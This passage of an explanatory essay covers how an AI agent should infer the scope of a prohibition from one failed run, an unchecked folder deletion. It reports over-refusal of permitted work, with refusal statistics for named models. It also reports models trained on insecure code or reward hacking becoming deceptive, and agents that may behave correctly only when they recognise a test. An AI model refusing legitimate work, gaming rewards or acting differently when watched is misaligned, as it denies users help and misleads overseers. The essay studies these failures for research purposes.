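The third row guards against rewarding a claim to have checked instead of the check itself. A reward model trained without the last row could still treat a long report as partly making up for an unchecked deletion. Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so these pairs require either a separate reward model or the tie loss added to DPO's own scores. If annotators can say which feature decided their choice, their answers also show which features the ties should vary.

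## How widely to apply the prohibition

Even when everyone agrees that the missing backup check was the fault, the learner still has to decide where the prohibition applies. It must choose among the four rules left from the original count, which differ only in whether they require administrator rights, a shared server, both or neither. It must also choose how abstractly to describe the fault, since what the agent did could be described as deleting a folder, destroying data or doing something that nobody could undo. The original count missed this second choice because it treated the wording of each feature as fixed.

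The table gives four descriptions of increasing breadth, with invented numbers of cases.

| Level | Forbidden unless the agent has checked for a way to undo it | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleting this folder | 1 |
| 2 | Deleting any shared folder on this server | 10 |
| 3 | Deleting any data anywhere | 100 |
| 4 | Doing anything that may be irreversible | 1,000 |

Each level covers everything in the levels above it. The bad run therefore fits all four, and repeating the same failure would not rule out any of them.

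### Chosen examples and accidents

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, study the same problem in children who learn words. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" might think that the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the next three feps are Dalmatians too, all three meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" becomes much more plausible. It would be a strange coincidence if a random selection of dogs contained nothing but Dalmatians. The **size principle** expresses this as

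P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)^n

for n examples that the rule covers. If it fails to cover one of them, the probability is 0. Multiplying by each rule's prior probability and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives the updated probabilities.

For a prohibition, the teacher draws examples from the forbidden cases. Suppose the four levels are equally plausible at first, and the teacher picks the deleted folder at random from whatever the correct rule forbids. The levels then get weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which gives level 1 a probability of 90%. If the teacher's second example is a different shared folder on the same server, level 1 is ruled out and the probability of level 2 rises to 99%.

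If the example merely happened to occur, it is just as likely under a broad rule as under a narrow one, so the rules that fit it keep the same relative probabilities they had before it was seen.

| Level | One example, chosen by teacher | Two examples, chosen by teacher | One example, accidental | Two examples, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 9% | 99% | 25% | 33% |
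| 3 | 0.9% | 1% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 25% | 33% |

The chance that the prohibition covers a new case is the total probability of the rules that forbid that case. After one example, the chance that an unchecked deletion on another server is forbidden is 1% if a teacher chose the example and 50% if the example arose by accident.

Failed runs are usually closer to accidents, because the agent chose the folder and nobody drew it from a list of forbidden acts. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment on this distinction. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each a fep. Adults and preschool children then applied the word only to objects of that narrow kind. In the other condition, the experimenter named just the first object and asked the learner to find two more. The learners ended up with nearly the same three examples but extended the word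 to the broader category. Perfors (2014) states that the size principle applies only if a teacher who knows the concept draws the examples from it.

A learner can misjudge whether a teacher chose its examples. If it assumes a teacher chose 50 logged failures that all came from one server, it will conclude that the prohibition applies only to that server. If it treats a carefully chosen list as a series of accidents, it will ignore what the teacher left out. Failure logs are also partly selected, since people mostly report deletions that caused visible trouble.

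Repeating an example adds no evidence about how far a prohibition extends, so ten replays of one failed run count as a single example. Four-year-olds likewise narrowed a word's meaning after seeing three distinct but similar objects, but not after hearing the same object named three times.

The starting probabilities also matter. If the learner considers level 3 a hundred times as plausible as level 1, one chosen example leaves the two equally likely. A learner that started with no preference among all possible rules could not generalise at all.

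A teacher can also limit how broadly the rule applies. If the teacher lets the agent delete its own temporary files unchecked, that rules out levels 3 and 4 as worded. A remark such as "this is one of our rules about deletion" rules out level 4, much as a child who hears "feps are a kind of dog" learns that the word doesn't cover all animals.

The same calculation applies to the shared features. Suppose there are 100 kinds of unchecked deletion. Half involve administrator rights, half happen on shared servers, and a quarter have both features. All the teacher's examples so far involve administrators on shared servers.

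| Where the rule applies | Cases | After one chosen example | After three chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 100 | 11% | 1% |
| Only for administrators | 50 | 22% | 10% |
| Only on shared servers | 50 | 22% | 10% |
| Only for administrators on shared servers | 25 | 44% | 79% |

If the examples are accidental, each of the four rules stays at 25% however many examples the learner sees. One bad example from an agent without administrator rights eliminates two of the rules, whether the example is accidental or deliberately chosen. A teacher who wants the rule to apply everywhere should therefore vary the features that don't matter, or a learner that assumes the examples were deliberately chosen will treat those features as conditions.

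### Keeping only what the explanation uses

A learner that knows why an example was bad can generalise from it without seeing any others. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe a program that sees a red box on a blue end table and has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. It receives four things:

- **The goal concept:** Stacking x on y is safe if y isn't fragile or x is lighter than y.
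- **The example:** The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. The description also includes irrelevant facts, such as colours and owners.
- **A domain theory:** Weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
- **An operationality criterion:** The finished rule may use only properties that the program can easily check, such as volume and density.

The program first proves that the example fits the goal concept. The box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, so it is lighter than the table. The program then works backwards through the proof and replaces the particular values with general conditions under which each step still holds. The resulting rule is that stacking x on y is safe if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. The rule omits colours and owners because they were not used in the proof.

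This rule is narrower than the goal concept. It covers only end tables, because the proof relied on their default weight, and it leaves out fragility, because the proof didn't use it.

For the server agent, the goal concept might be that a step is reckless if it destroys data somebody uses and the agent hasn't confirmed that a copy exists. The domain theory might add that deleting a folder destroys the data in it, and that somebody uses any data a working program depends on. The proof then uses the deletion, the dependent program and the missing check, but not the fact that several teams share the server. It might use the administrator rights to explain how the agent could delete the folder, but every successful deletion requires some permission, so the general condition would be "the agent can delete it". Of the four rules, only the one that applies everywhere remains, and the explanation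 limits it to data that somebody uses.

Mitchell and colleagues stress that the breadth of the rule depends strongly on how generally the learner's domain theory (what it already believes) is worded. If the theory covers only the deletion of folders, so will the prohibition, but if it covers the deletion of any data, the prohibition will include single files and database records. The operationality criterion also affects breadth, because the rule can refer to irreversible actions only if the agent can reliably recognise them. Otherwise it has to name particular commands. In *Explanation-Based Learning*, their reply to Mitchell and colleagues, DeJong and Mooney list the treatment of operationality among the framework's main inadequacies.

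Two examples can be combined into a narrower or a more general rule. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kedar-Cabelli for combining explanations, using a mug that people can grasp by its handle and a styrofoam cup they can grasp because it is conical. The combined rule can require a handle or a conical shape, or it can require that the object be graspable, which is slightly more general but harder to check. Suppose the server agent deletes the folder and later sends an e-mail to thousands of wrong addresses without checking the list. The combined prohibition could name deletions and mass e-mails, or it could name all irreversible acts. The general version would also cover a mistaken payment, but only if the agent recognises that a payment is hard to reverse.

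The proof is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Mitchell and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect a complete theory in most real tasks. A theory may also contradict itself or take too long to apply. But even a weak theory of economics suggests that a company's cash reserves might affect its share price and that its president's middle initial probably doesn't. A language model's explanation of a failed run is usually this weaker kind of theory, so it can suggest which features to keep but can't prove that the resulting rule has the right scope.

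### How broadly a court's decision binds

Judges face the same problem when they learn rules from past cases. Under the doctrine of precedent, later courts must follow earlier decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*). But the facts of every case differ, as Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, notes in a speech about precedent. Lawyers therefore look for the **ratio decidendi**, the ground of the earlier decision that binds later courts.

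*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons for not simply adopting the rule that the judge stated: the judge may have stated no rule, the stated rule may be too wide or too narrow, or several appeal judges may have stated unrelated rules. Reviewers of failed runs can cause the same problems. "Never delete anything without asking me" is too wide if the reviewer cared only about other teams' data, and "don't touch that folder again" is probably too narrow.

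Arthur Goodhart proposed in 1930 that the ground of a decision is the facts the judge treated as material plus the conclusion based on them. Julius Stone objected that this doesn't determine how generally to describe each fact. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a famous illustration, a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords decided that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to someone who had not bought the product from it. The snail could stand for snails, foreign bodies or defects of any kind, and the bottle for bottled drinks, food or manufactured goods. Three descriptions of each give nine possible rules, all consistent with the list of material facts.

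Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best available but finds both of its key terms ambiguous. In Lücke's version, a fact is material if it is important for justifying the decision. Later courts should compare the actual facts of the old case with those of the new one by analogy, instead of generalizing them into classes and deducing the answer.

An agent's memory could work similarly. It would record the folder deletion and why it was wrong, and the agent would consider before each risky step whether that reason applied. This postpones the choice of level until the agent knows the details of the new case, which helps if nobody could have anticipated them. But the agent still has to decide whether sending a mass e-mail resembles deleting a folder in the relevant way. Two agents could disagree, and an operator would find it harder to predict what either would do.

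### Feedback applied where it doesn't belong

Language models can apply an instruction too broadly even when its wording limits it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which shouldn't affect messages to friends. Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of requests to which the feedback might apply, then writes requests to which it does apply.
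2. It also writes **near-scope** requests, which look related but should not trigger the feedback. For a rule about answering specific Python coding questions with code alone, one such request asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
4. The model answers all the requests as it normally would. Where the feedback applies, it also revises its answer to follow it.
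5. Training with DPO favours the revised answers over the originals where the feedback applies. On the other requests, the model trains on its own original answers, so that its behaviour there changes little.

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a seven-billion-parameter model. In the table, the middle column measures how much better the new answers followed the feedback where it applied (maximum 1). The last column measures how much behaviour changed on near-scope and unrelated requests (ideally 0).

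| Method | Improvement where feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt made the model follow it best, but also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. Asking the model to consider first whether the feedback applied halved this unwanted change, but made the model follow the feedback considerably less well where it did apply. The last two rows differ because of the examples of behaviour to preserve. Without them, DPO changed the model's answers more where the feedback didn't apply than it improved them where it did.

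These results come from a small, older model and mostly concern the style of its answers, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The general method is still useful for prohibitions. For the server agent, near-scope examples could include deleting its own temporary files and deleting a folder after confirming that a backup exists.

In C3PO, GPT-4 decides how far the feedback should extend when it writes the requests, and training then enforces that decision. A mistake at this stage could be serious for an agent. If GPT-4 wrongly treats overwriting a database as a near-scope case, training will preserve the agent's habit of overwriting databases without making a copy first. Somebody who knows the purpose of the prohibition should therefore check the near-scope examples, which are the most likely to be misclassified.

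### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than the examples suggest. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, about 20% of the time.

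If the model had followed the size principle, thousands of examples that all involved code would almost certainly have taught it a lesson limited to code. Training alone evidently doesn't enforce that preference for the narrower lesson. The experiment shows that narrow training examples don't guarantee a narrow effect. It doesn't show that prohibitions spread equally far, because it taught the model to imitate bad behaviour, not to avoid it.

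When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same kind of code did not lead to the broader misbehaviour. The request gave an innocent reason for the code, so the examples no longer suggested that the model should harm its users.

**Inoculation prompting** uses this effect deliberately, by adding an instruction during training that accounts for the unwanted behaviour and leaving it out afterwards. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with prompts telling the model that it always spoke Spanish. Without that instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish, so only the capitals generalised.

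Anthropic researchers reported a similar result for cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive in other situations. Adding a line to the training prompt to make cheating acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still learned to cheat.

The same mechanism could make a prohibition too narrow. If every training example of a backup check follows an instruction to check for backups, the agent may learn to check only when someone tells it to. Leaving the instruction out of some examples would make the agent less dependent on it. The trainer should also test the agent without the instruction.

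Giving the reason for a rule might set its scope better than stating the rule alone. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours explained values and judgement over rigid rules. Its example is a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help them, which might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. This is a developer's argument for its approach, not a comparison of models trained with and without reasons, but it fits the logic of explanation-based generalisation, in which the reason determines which features matter. For example, "check for a backup because nobody can recreate the data" suggests that the rule exempts temporary files and also covers overwriting, neither of which follows from "check for a backup before deleting".

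### Too narrow or too broad

The learner doesn't have to act on whichever rule is most likely. If there is a probability p that the prohibition covers a new case, applying it is worthwhile when

p > c / (c + L)

where c is the cost of obeying the prohibition when it doesn't apply and L is the expected loss from ignoring it when it does. Suppose that a backup check takes one minute and that wrongly skipping one costs an average of eight hours of work. The threshold is then 1/481, or about 0.2%. If the prohibition instead forbids deletion altogether and costs an hour of extra work each time, the threshold is 60/540, or 11%.

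| New case | Chance that it is forbidden, one example chosen by teacher | Chance that it is forbidden, one accidental example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting another shared folder on this server | 10% | 75% |
| Deleting data elsewhere | 1% | 50% |
| Another irreversible act | 0.09% | 25% |

After one example chosen by a teacher, the agent should check for backups before every deletion, even though there is a 90% chance that the rule concerns only one folder. After the same example, a total ban on deletion shouldn't extend even to the other shared folders. After an accidental example, both the check and the ban should apply to all three kinds of case. How widely a prohibition should apply therefore depends partly on what it demands, and a precaution that takes little effort can reasonably cover many cases where it turns out to be unnecessary.

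The loss also varies from case to case. Checking 2,000 temporary files at a minute each would take more than 33 hours and protect nothing of value, because the agent can recreate them. An exception for these files is worth making even if the rule is otherwise broad.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easily people notice them. When a rule is too narrow, the agent eventually causes another failure, which may be damaging but shows where the rule fell short. When a rule is too broad, the agent avoids acceptable actions and never produces the successful runs that would show they were acceptable. Users may see only a slow or unhelpful agent. To find excess breadth, someone therefore has to deliberately test cases that the rule should allow.

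Two more questions on the form for a faulty step would help to set the boundaries: which step is least like this one but still forbidden, and which is most like it but acceptable? For the server agent, the answers might be overwriting a database without a copy and deleting its own temporary files unchecked. Levels 1 to 3 don't forbid the overwriting, and level 4 forbids the deletion too, so the teacher needs a different description, such as "don't destroy data that you can't recreate unless you have confirmed that a copy exists".

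## Checking which prohibition was learned

Rerunning the original task reveals very little about what the server agent has learned. An agent that now avoids unchecked deletions will leave the shared folder alone, but so will one that avoids deleting whole folders, one that avoids all deletion, and one that has stopped using the command line. Telling them apart requires testing the agent in situations where these rules would lead to different actions.

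### A crossed test of step 7

1. **List the rival rules.** Start with the features of the faulty step, then add the symptom, a much broader rule and the possibility that the agent learned nothing.
2. **Find cases on which they disagree.** If two rules predict the same action in every case, add a case that separates them.
3. **Build the cases from the original run.** Neighbouring cases should differ in only one feature.
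4. **Run each case repeatedly**, on the agent as it was before training as well as after.

Crossing the backup check with the size of the deletion gives four cases. Each starts from the restored state just before step 7, with the confirmation prompt off, as in the original run. "Refuses" means the agent doesn't delete straight away, whether it declines or looks for a backup first.

| Rule learned | No check, whole folder | No check, single file | Check, whole folder | Check, single file |
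|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete without a backup check | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes | Deletes |
| Never delete a whole folder | Refuses | Deletes | Refuses | Deletes |
| Never delete a whole folder without a check | Refuses | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Never delete without a check, and never delete a whole folder | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes |
| Never delete anything, or never with the prompt off | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
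| Nothing, or only "never restart a program" | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

These cases can't separate the two rules in the fifth row. Repeating the test with the prompt on separates them, because only the general ban would then lead to four refusals.

A tester who changes the features of the bad step only one at a time would miss the fourth row. If the agent has checked for a backup, it still refuses because it would be deleting the whole folder. If it has to delete only one file, it still refuses because it hasn't checked for a backup. The tester would conclude that neither feature matters. This overdetermination makes the but-for test fail, and only changing both features together reveals it.

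In a fifth useful case, the agent looks for a backup and finds none. If it then deletes the folder anyway, it has learned to check for a backup but not to act on the result.

### How many runs each case needs

Thirteen runs per case are enough to tell a refusal rate of 90% from one of 50%, if the tester counts ten or more refusals as 90%. An agent with a rate of 50% reaches ten 4.6% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% falls short 3.4% of the time. The four cases therefore take 52 runs. To compare two cases without assuming either rate, the tester needs about 20 to 25 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

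Many benchmarks use fewer trials per case. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research questions, uses five, as does *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether agents proceed or hold back at risky points in office work. An agent that refuses half the time will refuse at least four times out of five in 19% of such tests. This matters little for an average over many cases, but it makes five trials too unreliable for diagnosing a single case.

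The runs should also vary the folder, the server and the wording of the task. Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of nine commercial models, found that precision depended more on the number of different requests than on the number of repetitions of each.

### Small edits that change the right answer

The method comes from research on text classifiers. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. The table shows how accurately a small neural network distinguished positive reviews from negative ones.

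| Trained on | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

In the original reviews, a film's genre helped predict the verdict. An edit reverses the verdict but keeps the genre, so training on both versions removes the connection between them. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on the edited reviews, but lost more than 30 points on a similar test of whether one sentence follows from another.

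Edits can also be incomplete. The follow-up paper, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), shows that edited data help less when editors change only some of the relevant features.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied such edits to test data. A **contrast set** consists of small variations on one test example, most of which change the right answer. **Consistency** is the share of sets in which a model gets every member right, including the original. In the crossed test, an agent that refuses everything gets two of the four cases right, and an agent with the fourth row's rule gets three right, but both have a consistency of zero.

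Models from 2020 were 93.8% accurate on the original film reviews and 84.2% accurate on the edited versions, with a consistency of 77.8%. On a reading test that required arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. The researchers also tested people on four of the sets. People did nearly as well on the edited examples as on the originals in three sets and lost 6.8 points in the fourth, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder.

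### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmful requests used as negative examples in safety training often contain violent or criminal words. A model that learns to refuse requests because of those words will also refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon. Researchers have measured this misattribution extensively. XSTest (2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts written by hand to resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (2024) expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts, with a difficult subset and 600 toxic prompts as a control.

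Current models have nearly solved XSTest. In tests from August 2026, Jordan found refusal rates of only 0.4% to 2.8%. The difficult part of OR-Bench still produced many refusals:

| Model | Refused by the model | Blocked by a separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | – |

Opus 5 itself refused least often, but including the classifier's blocks, its users would have received no answer to 23.6% of the prompts.

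A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles harder cases. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with performance on newly generated harmless questions, while OR-Bench scores had a clear positive one. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.84), which is to be expected if the models differed mainly in general caution.

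### Tracing refusals to particular words

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately created the misattribution. They trained a model on 256 harmful requests, each answered with an explanation of the danger. In each of five versions, they added a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" only where the request contained a chosen word. They then tested each word with 50 harmless requests that contained it.

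| Word | Answered, no stock refusals in training | Answered, stock refusals tied to this word |
|---|---|---|
| shoot | 88% | 72% |
| steal | 64% | 52% |
| drug | 80% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 36% |

The last row exaggerates the effect, because answers to "money" requests also fell to 42% when the refusals were tied to any of the other words. But each word's requests were answered least often when the refusals were tied to that word. In the main experiment, a model trained on stock refusals followed by reasons answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on the reasons alone raised this to 71%, and reasons that named the specific request raised it to 80%, while the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2% to 4% or 5%. Stating what was wrong with a particular request evidently helped the model learn which feature made it forbidden.

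*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) works in the other direction, starting from harmless requests that eight open models refused. Replacing one suspect word with a synonym reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. Single words therefore explain some of these refusals, but not all.

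Deployed systems also react to changes that leave a request's meaning intact. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to make one choice between a gamble and a certain outcome on 89% of calls when the gamble was listed first, but on only 1% when the certain outcome was listed first. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused no requests containing a grid of forty digits when the digits were written compactly, but refused 44% when the same digits had spaces between them.

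### A crossed test for agents

For *AgentBoundary* (2026), Yang, Mi and colleagues built 1,000 groups of four related tasks in simulated environments. Within each group, they varied whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. The table shows the tasks that look risky but are permitted and those that look safe but are not permitted.

| Agent | Looks risky but permitted: completed | Looks routine but forbidden: handled safely |
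|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The first four agents don't judge by appearance alone, or they would have carried out the routine-looking forbidden tasks. Their results resemble the fourth row of the server table, where either feature is enough for a refusal, but a general reluctance to act would produce similar results in these two columns. Inability probably doesn't explain Qwen3.8-27B's results, since its uncensored version completed 90% of the permitted tasks.

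*SteerBench-Work* found a similar imbalance. Models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back. Always proceeding would have scored 52.8% overall and always holding back 47.2%, so an agent could score near 50% without using any judgement.

### From symptom to repair

The way the agent goes wrong suggests which label or example to add next:

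| What the agent does after training | What it probably blamed | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a tool that was merely present, such as the command line | The tool | Accepted runs that use the tool, including a deletion after a backup check |
| Drops a harmless habit, such as reading logs after an error | A later step of the failed run | A step-level label on step 7, and pairs of runs that differ only in the habit, labelled as ties |
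| Repeats the offence in a new setting, such as overwriting a database without a copy | The right feature, but too narrowly | A bad example from the new setting that shares only the fault, with the reason stated |
| Corrects only the symptom, such as stopping dependent programs so that no error appears | The error message | An unchecked deletion that causes no error, labelled bad, and an accepted run that meets an error |

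The comparison with the untrained agent matters here, because an agent that never read logs hasn't dropped the habit.

Some evidence supports the repair in the first row. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) added pairs of requests about the same event or institution, one asking for an explanation and the other for persuasion. Training on these pairs sharply reduced needless refusals. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action, using examples of needless refusals, unsafe actions and decisions that were already correct. With GPT-5.5, this raised completion of the risky-looking permitted tasks from 28.7% to 57.8%, with no loss of safety on the routine-looking forbidden ones. Without this training, the revising model raised completion to 46.7% but reduced safety to 87.6%.

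The problem in the third row is common. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta and Saha (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. For 10% to 52% of the requests that a model refused in conversation, its behaviour with tools did not match the refusal. A prohibition on describing an action therefore needs separate examples in which the agent could carry out the action.

After a repair, the tester needs new cases. If the original test cases go into the training data, the agent may learn to recognise them without learning the rule.

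### What the results leave open

Accuracy on held-out runs can't replace the crossed test if those runs come from the same source as the training data. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 held-out deletions, a whole folder and a missing check are both present or both absent. If the missing check is the real fault, a rule that blames whole folders will still classify 99% of these deletions correctly. In the crossed test, where only one of the two features is present in half the cases, the same rule is right only 50% of the time. The reward models that led robots to learn useless behaviour had also predicted held-out preferences well.

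The crossed test has limits too. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong boundary but can't confirm that it has learned the right one. Testing all combinations of the three features of step 7 takes eight cases, or 104 runs at 13 per case. Testing all combinations of the 14 features in the original example would take 212,992 runs and still miss any feature that nobody had listed. It also wouldn't detect unrelated changes, such as the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code.

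A tester also can't tell from a refusal alone what caused it. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the system returned no text for 266 of 305 refused medical questions, which suggests that a filter blocked them before the model answered. The other 39 responses contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system withheld. Retraining the model might not remove refusals caused by a filter, so the tester should record whether the model or a filter produced each refusal, when the system shows this.

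The result may apply only to the version of the system that the tester used. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim in all 15 runs on its website, but in none through the programming interface. If an agent checks for backups only when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises won't reveal that it skips the check at other times.
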